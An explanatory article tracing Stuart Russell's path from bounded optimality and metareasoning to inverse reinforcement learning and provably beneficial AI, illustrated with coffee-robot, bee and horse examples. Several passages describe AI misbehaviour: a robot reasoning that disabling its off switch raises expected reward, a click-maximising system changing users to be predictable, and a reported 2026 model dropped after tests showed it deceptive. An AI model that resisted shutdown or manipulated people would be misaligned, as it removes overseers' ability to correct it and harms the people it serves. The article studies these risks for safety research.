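# How Stuart Russell turned inverse reinforcement learning into the provably beneficial AI program

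## The ideas and the people needed to follow the story

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, companies and thermostats. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, largely as a way to study animals and people. Between 2013 and 2019 he made it the core of a program for AI safety. In this program, machines should serve human preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are, and designers should be able to prove, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with such a machine. Russell calls a machine that meets this standard "provably beneficial".

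Russell was born in Portsmouth, England, in 1962, studied physics at Oxford and received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1986, according to Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell*. He then joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, where he still teaches. With Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook since the mid-1990s. Over 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by Cambridge's Bennett School. The book presents AI as the design of agents that act rationally, so when Russell later criticized the field's basic assumptions, he was also criticizing what he had taught. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre at Berkeley. He was still its director in November 2026, according to Hindustan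 Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

### Rewards, policies and a cup of coffee

Suppose a household robot has to make the morning coffee. To express this job mathematically, its designer divides the morning into one-minute steps and represents the situation at each step as a state, such as no coffee yet, beans ground, full cup on the table, or coffee on the floor. In every state the robot can take certain actions, such as grinding, pouring or waiting. Actions sometimes go wrong, so the designer also needs transition probabilities, written $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ measures how good it is for the robot to take action $a$ in state $s$, say 10 for handing over a full cup and 0 for everything else. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ minutes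 away by $\gamma^t$.

These five ingredients make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$, is the discounted reward it earns on average:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

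With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can compare two policies. The hasty policy delivers the cup after two minutes half the time, and otherwise knocks it over and delivers nothing. The careful policy always delivers the cup after five minutes. The hasty policy is worth $0.5 \times 0.9^2 \times 10 = 4.05$ and the careful one $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$, so the robot should choose the careful one. A discount factor of 0.6 gives less weight to later rewards and reverses the order, making the hasty policy worth 1.8 and the careful one about 0.8.

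A real kitchen offers far too many policies to compare one by one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual way around this, an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

In words, the best value obtainable from a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action is likely to lead to. If the designer knows all the probabilities, a computer can solve the equation directly, at least for small problems. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody has specified the probabilities. The robot tries things, receives rewards, and after each attempt nudges its estimate of an action's value towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the state it reached. It learns a good policy this way,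 but somebody still has to supply the reward. That is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but much harder for cooking or cleaning.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by inferring an unknown reward from known behavior. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown objects in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning. Formally, the observer has every part of the Markov decision process (MDP) except the reward function, along with a sample of someone's actions, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best choice.

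Usually, more than one reward function fits the same behavior. The patient reward function above could explain why a person follows the careful coffee routine. But an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.6 who counted a spill as −10 would behave exactly the same way, because the hasty policy would then have an average value of zero. Rawat and Rust call this the identification problem. It also troubles economists, who since the 1970s and 1980s have used closely related mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices.

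Finding a reward function has an advantage over copying behavior, because the function still applies when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where a very high tax on new cars had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly how buyers would react to a lower one. Economists estimated what Danish buyers wanted from cars and then calculated what those buyers would do under other taxes. The same article describes how Google Maps inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to make recommendations, improving global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The economists used inferred preferences to predict what people would do, while Google used them to decide what a machine should do. Both uses date from almost the start of IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it both for acquiring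 a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system optimizes.

### Expected utility and the standard model

The figures 4.05 and 5.9 in the coffee example are expected utilities, which are averages of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea that a rational agent should maximize this average from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends, to Antoine Arnauld, who brought in probability in 1662. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an internal measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea an axiomatic basis. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximizing the expected value of some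 utility function. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

Early AI researchers borrowed this account of rationality to define intelligence. In their view, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and people supply the objectives. Russell calls this the standard model. For example, a route planner receives a cost function and a destination and finds the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy. Russell points out that other fields use the same approach. Control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize losses and economists maximize welfare, all with an objective that comes from outside the calculation.

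This has worked extremely well as engineering. But it makes the person who writes down the objective solely responsible for getting it right, and the theory doesn't help if that person makes a mistake.

### Harm without malice

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. He got his wish, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell has used the story for years to explain what goes wrong in the standard model. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives a mathematical version. A system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables, when the objective depends on only $k$ of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

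The coffee robot shows how this happens. Its reward function covers only the delivery of the cup and, through the discount factor, the time taken. A shortcut that saves one minute but ruins the carpet would raise the value of the job from 5.9 to about 6.6, with no penalty for the damage because the carpet does not appear in the reward function. In the Quanta interview, Russell gives the example of a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. Neither case involves ill will. Better planning does not help, because a more capable robot will find more shortcuts of this kind. Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always", because an omission does damage only when some action that sacrifices the omitted thing also improves the score.

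Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives an example closer to daily life. Social media companies commonly set their content-selection algorithms to maximize clicks. Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. For this he cites a 2019 magazine article he co-wrote, so it is safer to treat the example as an argument about incentives than as a measured effect.

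The warning goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. When he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game with badly chosen rules and wins on points at the cost of national survival. People who use such machines, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

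Wiener limited that sentence to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is over. Russell's slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* quote the sentence without this condition, keeping only the point that we cannot interfere effectively. This small cut removes Wiener's reason, and Russell gives a different one on the following slide. It is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead", as he puts it, so a machine with almost any goal improves its chances by staying in existence, and also by acquiring more resources. These are instrumental goals, which follow from the goal the machine was given without anyone programming them in.

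If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the coffee robot off before it delivers the cup, the value of the careful policy falls from 5.9 to 5.3. Disabling the switch restores the lost 0.6, so a machine that maximizes expected reward will disable it if doing so reduces the reward by less than that. Wiener's machine escapes control because people are too slow, while Russell's has an incentive to prevent them from intervening. The argument requires the robot to have a way to disable the switch and a model of the world that includes the switch and its effects, and present-day kitchen appliances have neither. A main subject of Russell's disputes with other AI researchers was how soon more general machines would have both, and whether anyone would be foolish enough to build them this way.

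### From 1989 to 2026

Russell's path from the study of rational choice to a safety program has ten main episodes, some of which overlap.

| Years | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1989–1997 | Work on bounded optimality and metareasoning: how a machine with limited computing time should decide |
| 1998 | The short conference paper that posed IRL |
| 2000 | The first IRL algorithms, with Andrew Ng |
| 2013–2015 | Russell's turn to the risks of advanced AI |
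| 2014–2019 | Public debates with sceptical AI researchers |
| 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, later renamed the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows |
| 2016 | The founding of CHAI |
| 2017 | The off-switch game, a small model of whether a machine will let a person turn it off |
| 2019 | The book *Human Compatible*, with its three principles for beneficial machines |
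| 2016–2026 | Use and criticism of the program by machine learning researchers |

In October 2026 OpenAI dropped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive. Russell discussed the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had taken it to mean machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. A month later he was again recommending systems that stay uncertain about their goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

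Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, distinguishes an "inference culture", whose members study choices to understand the world, from a "control culture", whose members want to act in it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, when it was meant to help explain animal behavior by inferring rewards, belonged mostly to the first. Provably beneficial AI belongs to the second. Russell and his colleagues had to add to IRL to turn a method for describing behavior into a proposal for controlling machines. A robot that watches its owner's mornings and infers a taste for coffee has learned a fact about the owner, but nothing in IRL itself obliges the robot to make the coffee, to ask when it is unsure, or to leave its off switch alone.

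## Bounded optimality and metareasoning, 1989 to 1997

The Bellman equation defines the best way for a robot to make the coffee, but it ignores the time the robot needs to solve it. If the robot computes until noon, the coffee will be too late for breakfast, however good the plan. Much of Russell's research before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) dealt with this problem. He wanted a definition of intelligence that a real machine, with limited speed and memory, could meet.

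He had run into the limits of computers as a schoolboy in the 1970s. He recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he took a box of punched cards by bus to Imperial College London every Wednesday to run his chess program. He had eight seconds of processor time, and reading and compiling the cards used about five. The other three were enough for one move, and then he went to the back of the queue.

As a doctoral student in the 1980s, Russell began to think that rational decision-making, as AI researchers then defined it, was impossible. He told Quanta Magazine that it would require an agent to optimize over the entire future of the universe. He estimated that flying to a conference to give a talk takes 1.3 billion physical actions, which no traveler plans one by one. People book a flight, intend to take a taxi at the other end, and leave the details until they get there. Chess programs avoid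 planning the whole game by looking about a dozen moves ahead and guessing how good the resulting positions are.

Both shortcuts work, but the classical theory of rationality could not explain why one shortcut is better than another. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes how he got past this difficulty. AI researchers had defined the rational action first and then tried to build machines that always choose it. This approach raises the question of what a machine should do when it cannot calculate what to do, which Russell concluded has no answer. His reading in philosophy had taught him to treat such a deadlock as a sign of a badly posed problem, so he changed the problem.

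### Four definitions of rationality

In a 1997 article on rationality and intelligence, Russell compared four properties that AI researchers might aim for. He had listed them two years earlier in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, written with Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist then at Cornell. That paper begins with perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it knows. Since choosing takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

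A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been right when it started to deliberate. Most AI theory of the period aimed at this standard, which is weak because it sets no limit on how long the agent can deliberate. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will choose the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

Under metalevel rationality, the agent also chooses which computations to do before it acts. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1971 as maximizing expected utility while accounting for the utility lost by deliberating. But choosing the best computations is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem.

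Bounded optimality avoids this problem by moving the choice from the agent to its designer, who can choose the agent's program but not its individual actions or computations. A bounded optimal agent runs the program that does best on its machine, averaged over the situations it is likely to meet. It may blunder in one chess position and waste time in another, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better overall.

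Economists had long studied bounded rationality, which Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, defines as the rationality of decision makers with limited abilities. Herbert Simon, who proposed studying it, mostly examined agents that stop deliberating once they find a good enough solution. For certain problems he could calculate how good a solution the agent should accept, but Russell and Subramanian objected that he had not compared different designs for the agent. They found a closer relative of their own idea in game theory, where limits on the players can change which behavior is rational. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If perfect reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to betray each other throughout. But the mathematician Abraham Neyman proved that nearly full cooperation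 becomes an equilibrium when each player is a sufficiently simple machine.

In the 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Eric Wefald proposed redefining AI as the design of bounded optimal agents, according to a student's summary of its first chapter (Furcy, 1999). Russell was more cautious by 1995, when he and Subramanian wrote that this redefinition "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

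### Deciding what to compute

Wefald, who died before the 1995 paper appeared, was also Russell's partner in the work on metareasoning, the problem of deciding which computations are worth doing before acting. They started from the idea that a computation has no value of its own. It pays only if it leads to a better action, and only if the improvement is worth more than the time:

$$\text{value of computing} = E[\text{value of the action chosen afterwards}] - \text{value of the best action now} - \text{cost of time}$$

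Suppose the best action a robot has found so far is worth 10. Computing for one more second reduces the value of whatever it does by 1 and has a 20 percent chance of finding an action worth 18. If the search fails, the robot can still take the action it already has, so before subtracting the loss from the delay, its final action is worth $0.2 \times 18 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11.6$ on average. That is an improvement of 1.6, or 0.6 after subtracting the loss, so the robot should go on computing. The break-even chance of success is 12.5 percent, and at 10 percent the improvement would be only 0.8, so the robot should act at once.

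*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of the book's third chapter, gives two reasons not to compute. The time used may outweigh the expected gain, or the result may be unable to change the choice. For example, if a robot can take an action worth 10 and its only other option is worth between 2 and 9, it could learn a great deal by studying that option but would still take the action worth 10.

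It can also make sense to analyze a move that looks worse than another. On Fridman's podcast, Russell gave the example of a chess player who has one move that guarantees a draw and another that will probably lose but might win. Further analysis of the first move is worth nothing, because its result is already certain. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the second move has a 30 percent chance of winning, it is worth 0.3 on average, less than the draw. But if further analysis would settle whether the second move wins, the player could choose it when it does and take the draw otherwise, for an average of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The analysis is therefore worth 0.15, minus the value of the time it takes.

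A program also needs time to estimate these values. In 1989 Russell and Wefald published a method for preparing part of the estimate in advance, so that a program could judge the likely effect of each computation quickly, though less accurately. A program that judges one second of search at a time can stop too early. Suppose one second of search never finds anything, but two seconds have a 50 percent chance of finding the action worth 18. Searching for two seconds would then gain 4 on average and lose 2 to the delay, but the program calculates a gain of zero and a loss of 1 for the first second, so it stops. Russell and Subramanian later conceded that there was no reason to suppose such approximations were optimal in any sense.

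They still worked well in games. Russell told Fridman that his group's programs for Othello and backgammon were much more efficient than alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, and could beat him. The Othello program also learned, and after a day it could exploit his smallest mistakes. He sees the same basic idea in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go players in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo looks 40 to 60 moves ahead along a few promising lines, whereas a search of every line to that depth would have to cover about $10^{200}$ possibilities. This resemblance does not show that DeepMind's researchers got the idea from Russell.

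### The best program for a given machine

Metareasoning improves an agent's use of its time, but it does not guarantee that the agent as a whole is the best possible. For that, Russell and Subramanian needed a formal definition. They start with a machine $M$ and the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs that $M$ can run. A utility function $U$ gives a number to each complete history of the world. Since the designer may not know exactly which environment the agent will face, there is a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible environments, each with a probability. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ of a program $l$ is the average utility of the histories that result when $M$ runs $l$ in those environments. A bounded optimal program is one with the highest value:

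$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A perfectly rational agent would follow the best of all conceivable rules for turning observations into actions, even if no machine could carry out that rule in time. Russell and Subramanian considered only programs for the machine $M$, which guarantees that a best one exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best average result at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

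Although it is easy to prove that a best program exists, finding it is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian turned to a much simpler case in which they could do both.

### Sorting the mail

An automated mail sorter scans the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. The machine can run several recognition procedures one after another, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter approaches, a signal interrupts the work and the machine acts on the best answer it has completed.

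If the machine knew its exact deadline, the best program would be the single most accurate procedure that fits into the time. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures may do better. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. If the machine runs all three in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds, the second after 7, and the third never finishes in time. The deadline has a 50 percent chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30 percent chance of falling later, so the expected quality is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Running only the most accurate procedure gives $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Running only the middle procedure also gives 0.25, so running the fastest one first makes no difference here.

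Running networks in sequence does help in their larger simulation. They assumed 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ after $t$ seconds, or 59 percent after one second, 83 percent after two and 99 percent after five. They found the optimal sequence with an algorithm they had proved correct, then compared it with the best single network and two rules of thumb. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7 percent better with no additional hardware. The sequence also kept its performance when arrival times became more irregular, because a fast network had usually produced some answer before the interruption. These results come from an assumed accuracy curve rather than tests on real letters, but under the model's assumptions the sequence is provably optimal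 among programs of its class.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

A program that is strictly optimal for one machine may lose that status when someone changes a chip. Computer scientists had met a similar problem in the study of ordinary algorithms, and had solved it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort a list grows with the square of its length or much more slowly, but not whether one step takes twice as long as another. Russell and Subramanian relaxed their definition in the same way. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments and against every rival program $l'$,

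$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $n$ measures the complexity of the environment, $V^*$ is a program's worst result among environments of that complexity, and $kM$ is machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. The program's design is basically right if it needs only a faster computer to match any other program.

With this weaker standard they could build programs that work for any deadline. Such a program runs a component designed for a deadline of 1 second, then components for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer. Suppose a program designed for the true deadline acts after $t$ seconds. The first deadline in the doubling series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and the runs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ in total. On a machine four times as fast, the all-purpose program therefore has an answer at least as good by time $t$. If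 its components are only asymptotically optimal, the required speed rises accordingly. In the simulated sorter, the all-purpose program on the faster machine was quicker and more accurate than the specially designed programs at every arrival rate they tried.

### Did this work prepare the later program?

The method of this work clearly resembles that of provably beneficial AI. Russell and Subramanian open their paper by asking which property researchers should try to prove of their systems, and remark that it should be one people care about. In 1995 that property was bounded optimality, and twenty years later Russell kept the word "provably" but changed the property to benefit for people. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016), he still worked from the assumption that a robot will solve whatever formal problem its designers define, and in 2017 he put this on a slide as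 "formal problem F". He also still wanted to redefine AI. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, his undated set of slides proposing provably beneficial AI, ends with a call for "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself".

On its own, this is weak evidence. Many theoretical computer scientists define a problem and then prove things about its solution. Russell recalled in 2017 that Michael Genesereth, with whom he worked as a doctoral student, wanted theorems in every paper. Someone with the same training could have arrived at provably beneficial AI without working on limited computation.

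The best documentary evidence for a closer connection is a grant that Russell won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, which has the same title as the project, gives the amount as $342,727. The last of the project's four objectives was to understand what the computational limits of people and machines mean for value alignment, and the technical abstract cites both rational metareasoning and bounded optimality as tools for this. "Moral metareasoning" refers to a machine's need to balance time spent working out the right thing to do against acting quickly. However, the technical approach centered on a cooperative version of IRL, and the older ideas were secondary. Kumar lists three papers from the project's first year. One is about planning by tree search, a topic close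 to Russell's old interests, but the other two are about inferring what people want.

The older ideas matter most when a machine tries to learn from people who cannot compute everything. Suppose a woman's best known action is worth 10 to her, and she judges that another second of thought has only a 10 percent chance of finding one worth 18. She will sensibly act at once. An observer who assumes that she is perfectly rational will conclude that the action she never found is worth no more than 10 to her, while one who allows for the time that thinking takes will conclude only that she did not expect the search to be worthwhile. In the grant proposal, Russell gives the example that our failure to cure cancer so far does not mean that we don't care about it.

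Other researchers also saw the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications, including one by Owain Evans on inferring the preferences of people who plan badly or act on impulse. Russell could add a theory of how a limited agent ought to behave. But that theory describes the best program a brain could run, and people may not be running it. In his 2017 account, Russell noted that researchers were reinterpreting many supposed human errors as the results of a well-designed program running on limited hardware. He also said that much of what people do is an accident of evolution. A machine that modeled every mistake as the best use of limited time would misread some of these accidents as preferences.

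Russell also uses metareasoning to question proposals to make advanced AI safe by building an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. In the undated slides, he asks whether a superintelligent oracle could work "without a metalevel agent directing its computations". To answer a hard question, a system must choose which of many possible computations to perform, and on his earlier account this is a decision problem like any other. An oracle might therefore contain an agent with a goal, which its designers had hoped to avoid, though Russell offers no proof of this.

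The early work took for granted the utility function that the later program questions. Russell and Subramanian placed it outside both the agent and the world the agent acts in. They treated it as a statement of the designer's problem and did not ask where it comes from or whether it is right. In the mail sorter, they set the utility of a correctly sorted letter at 1 and that of a misdirected one at 0, whether it contains a medical result or an advertisement. Their theorem on learning also assumes that the learner observes the utility obtained in every training episode. They called it "unlikely to be controversial" that a bounded optimal system is desirable in reality. By 2015 Russell was disputing this. In the abstract for the grant, he warned that better decision-making may lead to worse outcomes for humanity when a machine has the wrong objective. If the mail sorter's utility function is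 wrong, the 7 percent improvement may do harm.

Russell's recollections do not suggest that he was preparing a safety program in these years. "I can't claim to have thought too much about containment and control early on," he said in 2017, describing his younger self as a straightforward techno-optimist. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, he did ask what would happen if AI succeeded, but he says he did not then understand well why people would fail to keep control. In 2016, the year of the first paper on cooperative IRL, he also published an update of the 1997 article. Its abstract still presents bounded optimality as the best formal account of intelligence and does not mention human preferences. He was pursuing both lines of work at that point, and the grant shows him trying to connect them. The early work therefore gave him tools for the later program more than it led him to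 it.

The mathematics of 1995 could have accommodated the later idea. Russell and Subramanian averaged over many possible environments because a designer may not know which one the agent will face. They could have put an owner in each environment, varied the owner's wishes from one environment to the next, and defined utility as the satisfaction of those wishes, all without adding a symbol to their formula. The best program would then often have been one that finds out what the owner wants. But their mail sorter had no owner to learn from, and its only uncertainty was about when the next letter would arrive.

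## What the 1998 paper asked about animals and people

Three years after the mail sorter, Russell began to ask where a utility function comes from, though he asked it about animals and people as objects of study. He named the question inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page outline of a talk in the proceedings of the July 1998 Conference on Computational Learning Theory. The paper contains no IRL algorithm and no experiment, and much of it covers other topics.

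The paper is mainly about designing an agent that learns in an unpredictable and partly hidden world. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent knows which state it is in, but a coffee robot with an opaque tin does not know whether there are beans inside. It can instead estimate the probability that there are. Suppose its estimate starts at 50 percent, and it shakes the tin and hears a rattle, which it would hear 90 percent of the time with beans and 10 percent of the time without. Its estimate then rises to 90 percent. Russell proposed tracking such beliefs with a probabilistic network, a diagram of which variables influence which others from one moment to the next. The agent would learn the network from its own experience and use reinforcement learning to find out which actions bring the most reward under which beliefs.

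Russell had described a similar agenda in the abstract of a 1997 talk, *Uncertain Learning Agents*, though the abstract has nothing about inferring rewards. The 1998 paper's references show the same balance of interests, with fourteen of the 23 about building agents and nine about animals, people and firms.

### The problem statement

The second theme of the 1998 talk was whether reinforcement learning is a good model of how animals and people learn. Some researchers had already compared it with conditioning, in which an animal repeats whatever earned it food, and others had built reinforcement learning models of bees and songbirds. Every such model needs a reward function, and the modelers had simply assumed one. Russell argued that they should treat it as an unknown. The observer in his problem has up to three kinds of information:

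- records of what the agent does over time, under varied conditions
- records of what the agent senses, if the problem requires them
- a model of the environment, including the agent's body, if one exists

From these, the observer has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing.

The sensory records matter because an animal acts on what it perceives. A bee that lands beside a spider may not have seen it, in which case the landing is no evidence of how much the bee avoids spiders. The model of the body matters because an animal that seems unwilling to do something may be unable to do it. *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification* describes a mutation in one gene that allows some horses to amble at intermediate speeds, and to keep trotting or pacing at speeds where other horses gallop. An observer who did not know about the mutation might mistake this difference in ability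 for a difference in preference.

The problem statement also assumes that the agent is optimizing something. This fits poorly with Russell's work on bounded optimality, which started from the fact that no real agent can optimize perfectly. The references include none of his papers on that subject. But he did list as an open question what an observer should do when behavior is strongly inconsistent with optimality.

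### Why a horse breaks into a gallop

Ponies change from a walk to a trot at around 2 meters per second and from a trot to a gallop at 4 to 5, according to the same review of gaits. In 1981 the physiologists Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor published an explanation. They had trained small horses to walk, trot and gallop on a treadmill, even at speeds where the horses would normally have changed gait, and measured how much oxygen the animals used. Each gait had a speed at which it used the least oxygen per meter, and horses moving freely chose speeds close to these. Saving energy appeared to be the horse's reward function.

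Ten years later Taylor and Claire Farley found that ponies started to gallop at a speed where galloping still took more energy than trotting. When the ponies carried weights, they changed gait at a lower speed but at about the same peak force on their legs, so the force seemed to trigger the change. Russell used the two studies to show that a reward function is an empirical hypothesis, which can be wrong even when it is plausible and supported by data.

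Russell treated the 1991 result as a refutation, but biologists have been slower to do so. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, still cites Hoyt and Taylor for evidence that horses may choose gaits to save energy. Energy efficiency remains the most widely accepted explanation, according to *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, a 2024 study of four-legged robots, but there is no consensus on why animals change gait. This arguably helps Russell's case for investigating the reward, since decades of careful measurement have not settled what it is for horses.

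A force threshold is also not a reward function, because it only describes when the horse changes gait, which is part of its policy. To explain the policy with a reward function, we would have to add that leg strain lowers the reward, and specify by how much compared with lost energy. Russell listed several things a running animal might care about, including speed, efficiency, stability and wear on its muscles, tendons and bones, but he saw no way to know in advance how the animal weighs them.

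Dressage riders teach horses to keep to one gait at speeds where the horses would naturally change to another. Applying IRL to a dressage horse would therefore recover a mixture of what the horse wants and what its trainer has rewarded.

### What a bee wants besides nectar

Russell's evidence that reinforcement learning occurs in nature included a 1995 model of foraging bees by Read Montague, Peter Dayan and colleagues. They wanted to explain an experiment by the ecologist Leslie Real. As *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia* describes it, bees could choose between blue and yellow flowers with the same average amount of nectar, but the amount varied more in one color. The bees preferred the color whose nectar varied less.

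The simulated bee flies straight on or turns in a random direction, depending on how much nectar it expects ahead, and it learns from the difference between the expected and actual reward. Montague and colleagues took the idea from a real neuron. *Beyond prediction error*, a 2024 review of such models, explains that this neuron responds strongly to sugar, and that experimenters can train a bee to recognize a smell by activating the neuron instead of giving sugar. So there is good evidence that bees have something like a reward signal, but it is less clear what the signal measures over a whole foraging trip.

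Even if only nectar matters to a bee, the observer has to know how the value of nectar grows with the amount. Suppose every yellow flower holds 2 drops, while a third of blue flowers hold 6 drops and the rest are empty. Both colors average 2 drops, so a bee that values every drop equally has no reason to prefer either. If the value of nectar grows with the square root of the amount, a yellow flower is worth about 1.41 and a blue one averages about 0.82, so the bee should choose yellow.

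Bees may also dislike variable flowers because of the danger of running out of fuel. *Individual honey bee (Apis cerana) foragers adjust their fuel load* found that foragers set out with more food in their crops when the reward at a feeding site varied. Bees also dance less often to advertise a variable source, which reduces the risk to their nest mates. Both behaviors are hard to explain if a forager's only reward is the nectar in the flower.

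Flight time and predators make the problem harder still. Imagine a nearby patch with 5 drops of nectar, 2 minutes away, and a distant patch with 9 drops, 4 minutes away, where a spider is waiting. The bee chooses the nearby patch. A scientist who assumed that bees maximize nectar would have to call this a mistake and might conclude that bees learn badly. Now suppose that each minute of flight costs the bee as much as $c$ drops of nectar, and that the spider costs it as much as $d$ drops. The bee's choice is then correct if

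$$5 - 2c > 9 - 4c - d, \quad \text{or} \quad 2c + d > 4.$$

A bee that hates flying and ignores spiders would satisfy this condition, with $c = 2.5$ and $d = 0$. So would a bee that hardly minds flying but fears spiders, with $c = 0.5$ and $d = 3.5$. Watching the same choice repeatedly can't distinguish the two, but the scientist could take the spider away. If the bee now flies to the distant patch, it must mind a minute of flight less than losing 2 drops, and the spider must have mattered. If it stays with the nearby patch, it minds a minute of flight more than losing 2 drops. This is why Russell's problem statement requires observations of behavior under varied conditions.

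In Russell's songbird example, the reward is internal to the bird. A young songbird memorizes an adult's song, then practices until it can reproduce it. In Kenji Doya and Terrence Sejnowski's 1995 model, the bird makes small random changes to its singing and keeps those that bring it closer to the remembered song. The reward is the similarity between the two songs, and Doya and Sejnowski had to decide how to measure it. A bird might care more about rhythm than pitch, and an observer could learn this only from its singing.

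### Economists and engineers had asked first

Russell knew that economists had studied related questions. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa had published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard work on trade-offs between several goals, in 1976. An analyst using their methods might ask an official how much extra cost they would accept for a quieter airport, then build a utility function from the answers. These methods can't be used on bees, which can't answer such questions. Russell himself objected that the field dealt with single decisions with immediate results, whereas an animal's choices affect what it can do later.

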